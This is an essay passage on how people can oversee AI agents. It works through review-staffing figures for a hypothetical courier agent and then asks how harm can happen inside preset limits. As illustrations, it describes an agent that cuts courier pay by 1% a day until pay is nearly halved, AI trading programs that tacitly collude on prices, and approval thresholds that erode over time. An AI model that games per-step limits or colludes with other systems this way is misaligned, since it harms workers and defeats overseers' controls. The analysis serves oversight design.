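People often argue that agents act too fast for anyone to control each action, so human command has to work through limits set in advance. In an invented example that helps to test this, the courier agent runs in a smaller city, where it makes 4,000 decisions a day, including 80 account suspensions. A reviewer works 7.5 hours a day.

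| What people review | Decisions | Time for each | Total | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4,000 | 1 minute | about 67 hours | 9 |
| Suspensions only | 80 | 10 minutes | about 13 hours | 2 |

Reviewing every decision is possible at this size. If a reviewer costs the operator €25 an hour, review adds about 42 cents to each decision, which the operator could pay but may not want to. "Impossible" better describes reviewing every order on a platform that handles 3,000 an hour, which would need fifty reviewers working at the same time. Averages also understate the staff needed at the busiest hours. If 1,000 of the smaller city's decisions fall between seven and eight in the evening, the operator needs seventeen reviewers for that hour rather than nine.

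The better objection to reviewing everything is that most of the reviews would be worthless. When the agent offers an order to the nearest courier, the reviewer sees the same map and has nothing to add, and her review delays the delivery. After a few hundred of these, she will probably approve a suspension just as quickly. The second policy gives her ten minutes for each suspension, so she can phone the courier and the restaurant. A suspended courier gets ten times as much attention, and the operator pays for a fifth of the hours.

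The two reviewers would have 100 minutes left each day, in which they could check 100 of the other decisions, chosen at random. If one decision in a hundred contained a certain kind of error, they would have a 63% chance of drawing at least one example on the first day and a 99% chance within five days, although they would still have to recognise it.

The argument for limits set in advance therefore holds for the offers and the small pay changes, but not for the suspensions. Suspensions are few enough for people to decide each one properly, and the Platform Work Directive requires them to. The operator can have a person approve the serious acts and set limits for everything else, a division that China's three classes of decision and Singapore's critical points also allow.

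### Harm that stays within the limits

An agent can do serious harm without exceeding a limit. Suppose the operator lets the courier agent change the pay per delivery by at most 1% a day. The agent lowers it by 1% every day for 60 days, and a delivery that paid €5.00 now pays €2.74. A reviewer who checked one of these changes at random would see a cut of a few cents. The office assistant has a similar weakness if it needs approval only for payments above €500, because a fraudster who knows this can send twelve invoices for €490 each.

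The obvious remedy is to limit totals as well as individual steps. The operator could forbid the agent from cutting pay by more than 3% in a month, and the firm could cap monthly payments to each supplier. These limits are easy to set, and an inspector can check them. But they cover only the totals that someone thought to track. The fraudster could split payments across three supplier names, and the courier agent could offer longer trips for the same pay.

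Some harm builds up across several companies, so no single operator can see it. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs responded to each other's moves and gradually arrived at manipulated prices without communicating. The agents of competing delivery platforms might push down pay in the same way, each within its own operator's limits. Only an authority that could examine all the platforms would have much chance of noticing.

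Limits set in advance also depend on what people foresaw. If heavy snow makes half the city's deliveries late, the fraud check may misclassify the delays as theft and recommend 600 suspensions in a day. Reviewing them properly would take 100 hours, and the two reviewers have 15. They will either fall behind or approve suspensions without properly reviewing them. A rule that the agent stops and calls a manager after 100 recommendations would help, but the operator would need to think of it beforehand.

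A limit protects the interests of whoever sets it. The courier agent's operator has little reason to set a monthly pay floor, so the couriers would need a law or a collective agreement to get one. The Directive's evaluation every two years could come far too late, since pay in the example fell by almost half in two months.

Limits also tend to loosen. Claude Code users approved everything automatically about twice as often once they had experience, and a firm may likewise raise its spending threshold each time an approval prompt annoys someone. Each increase looks reasonable by itself, but after a year the assistant may be able to pay €20,000 without asking, an amount no director ever considered. Requiring a named director's written approval, as for new permissions, would help here too, especially if each increase expired after a few months.
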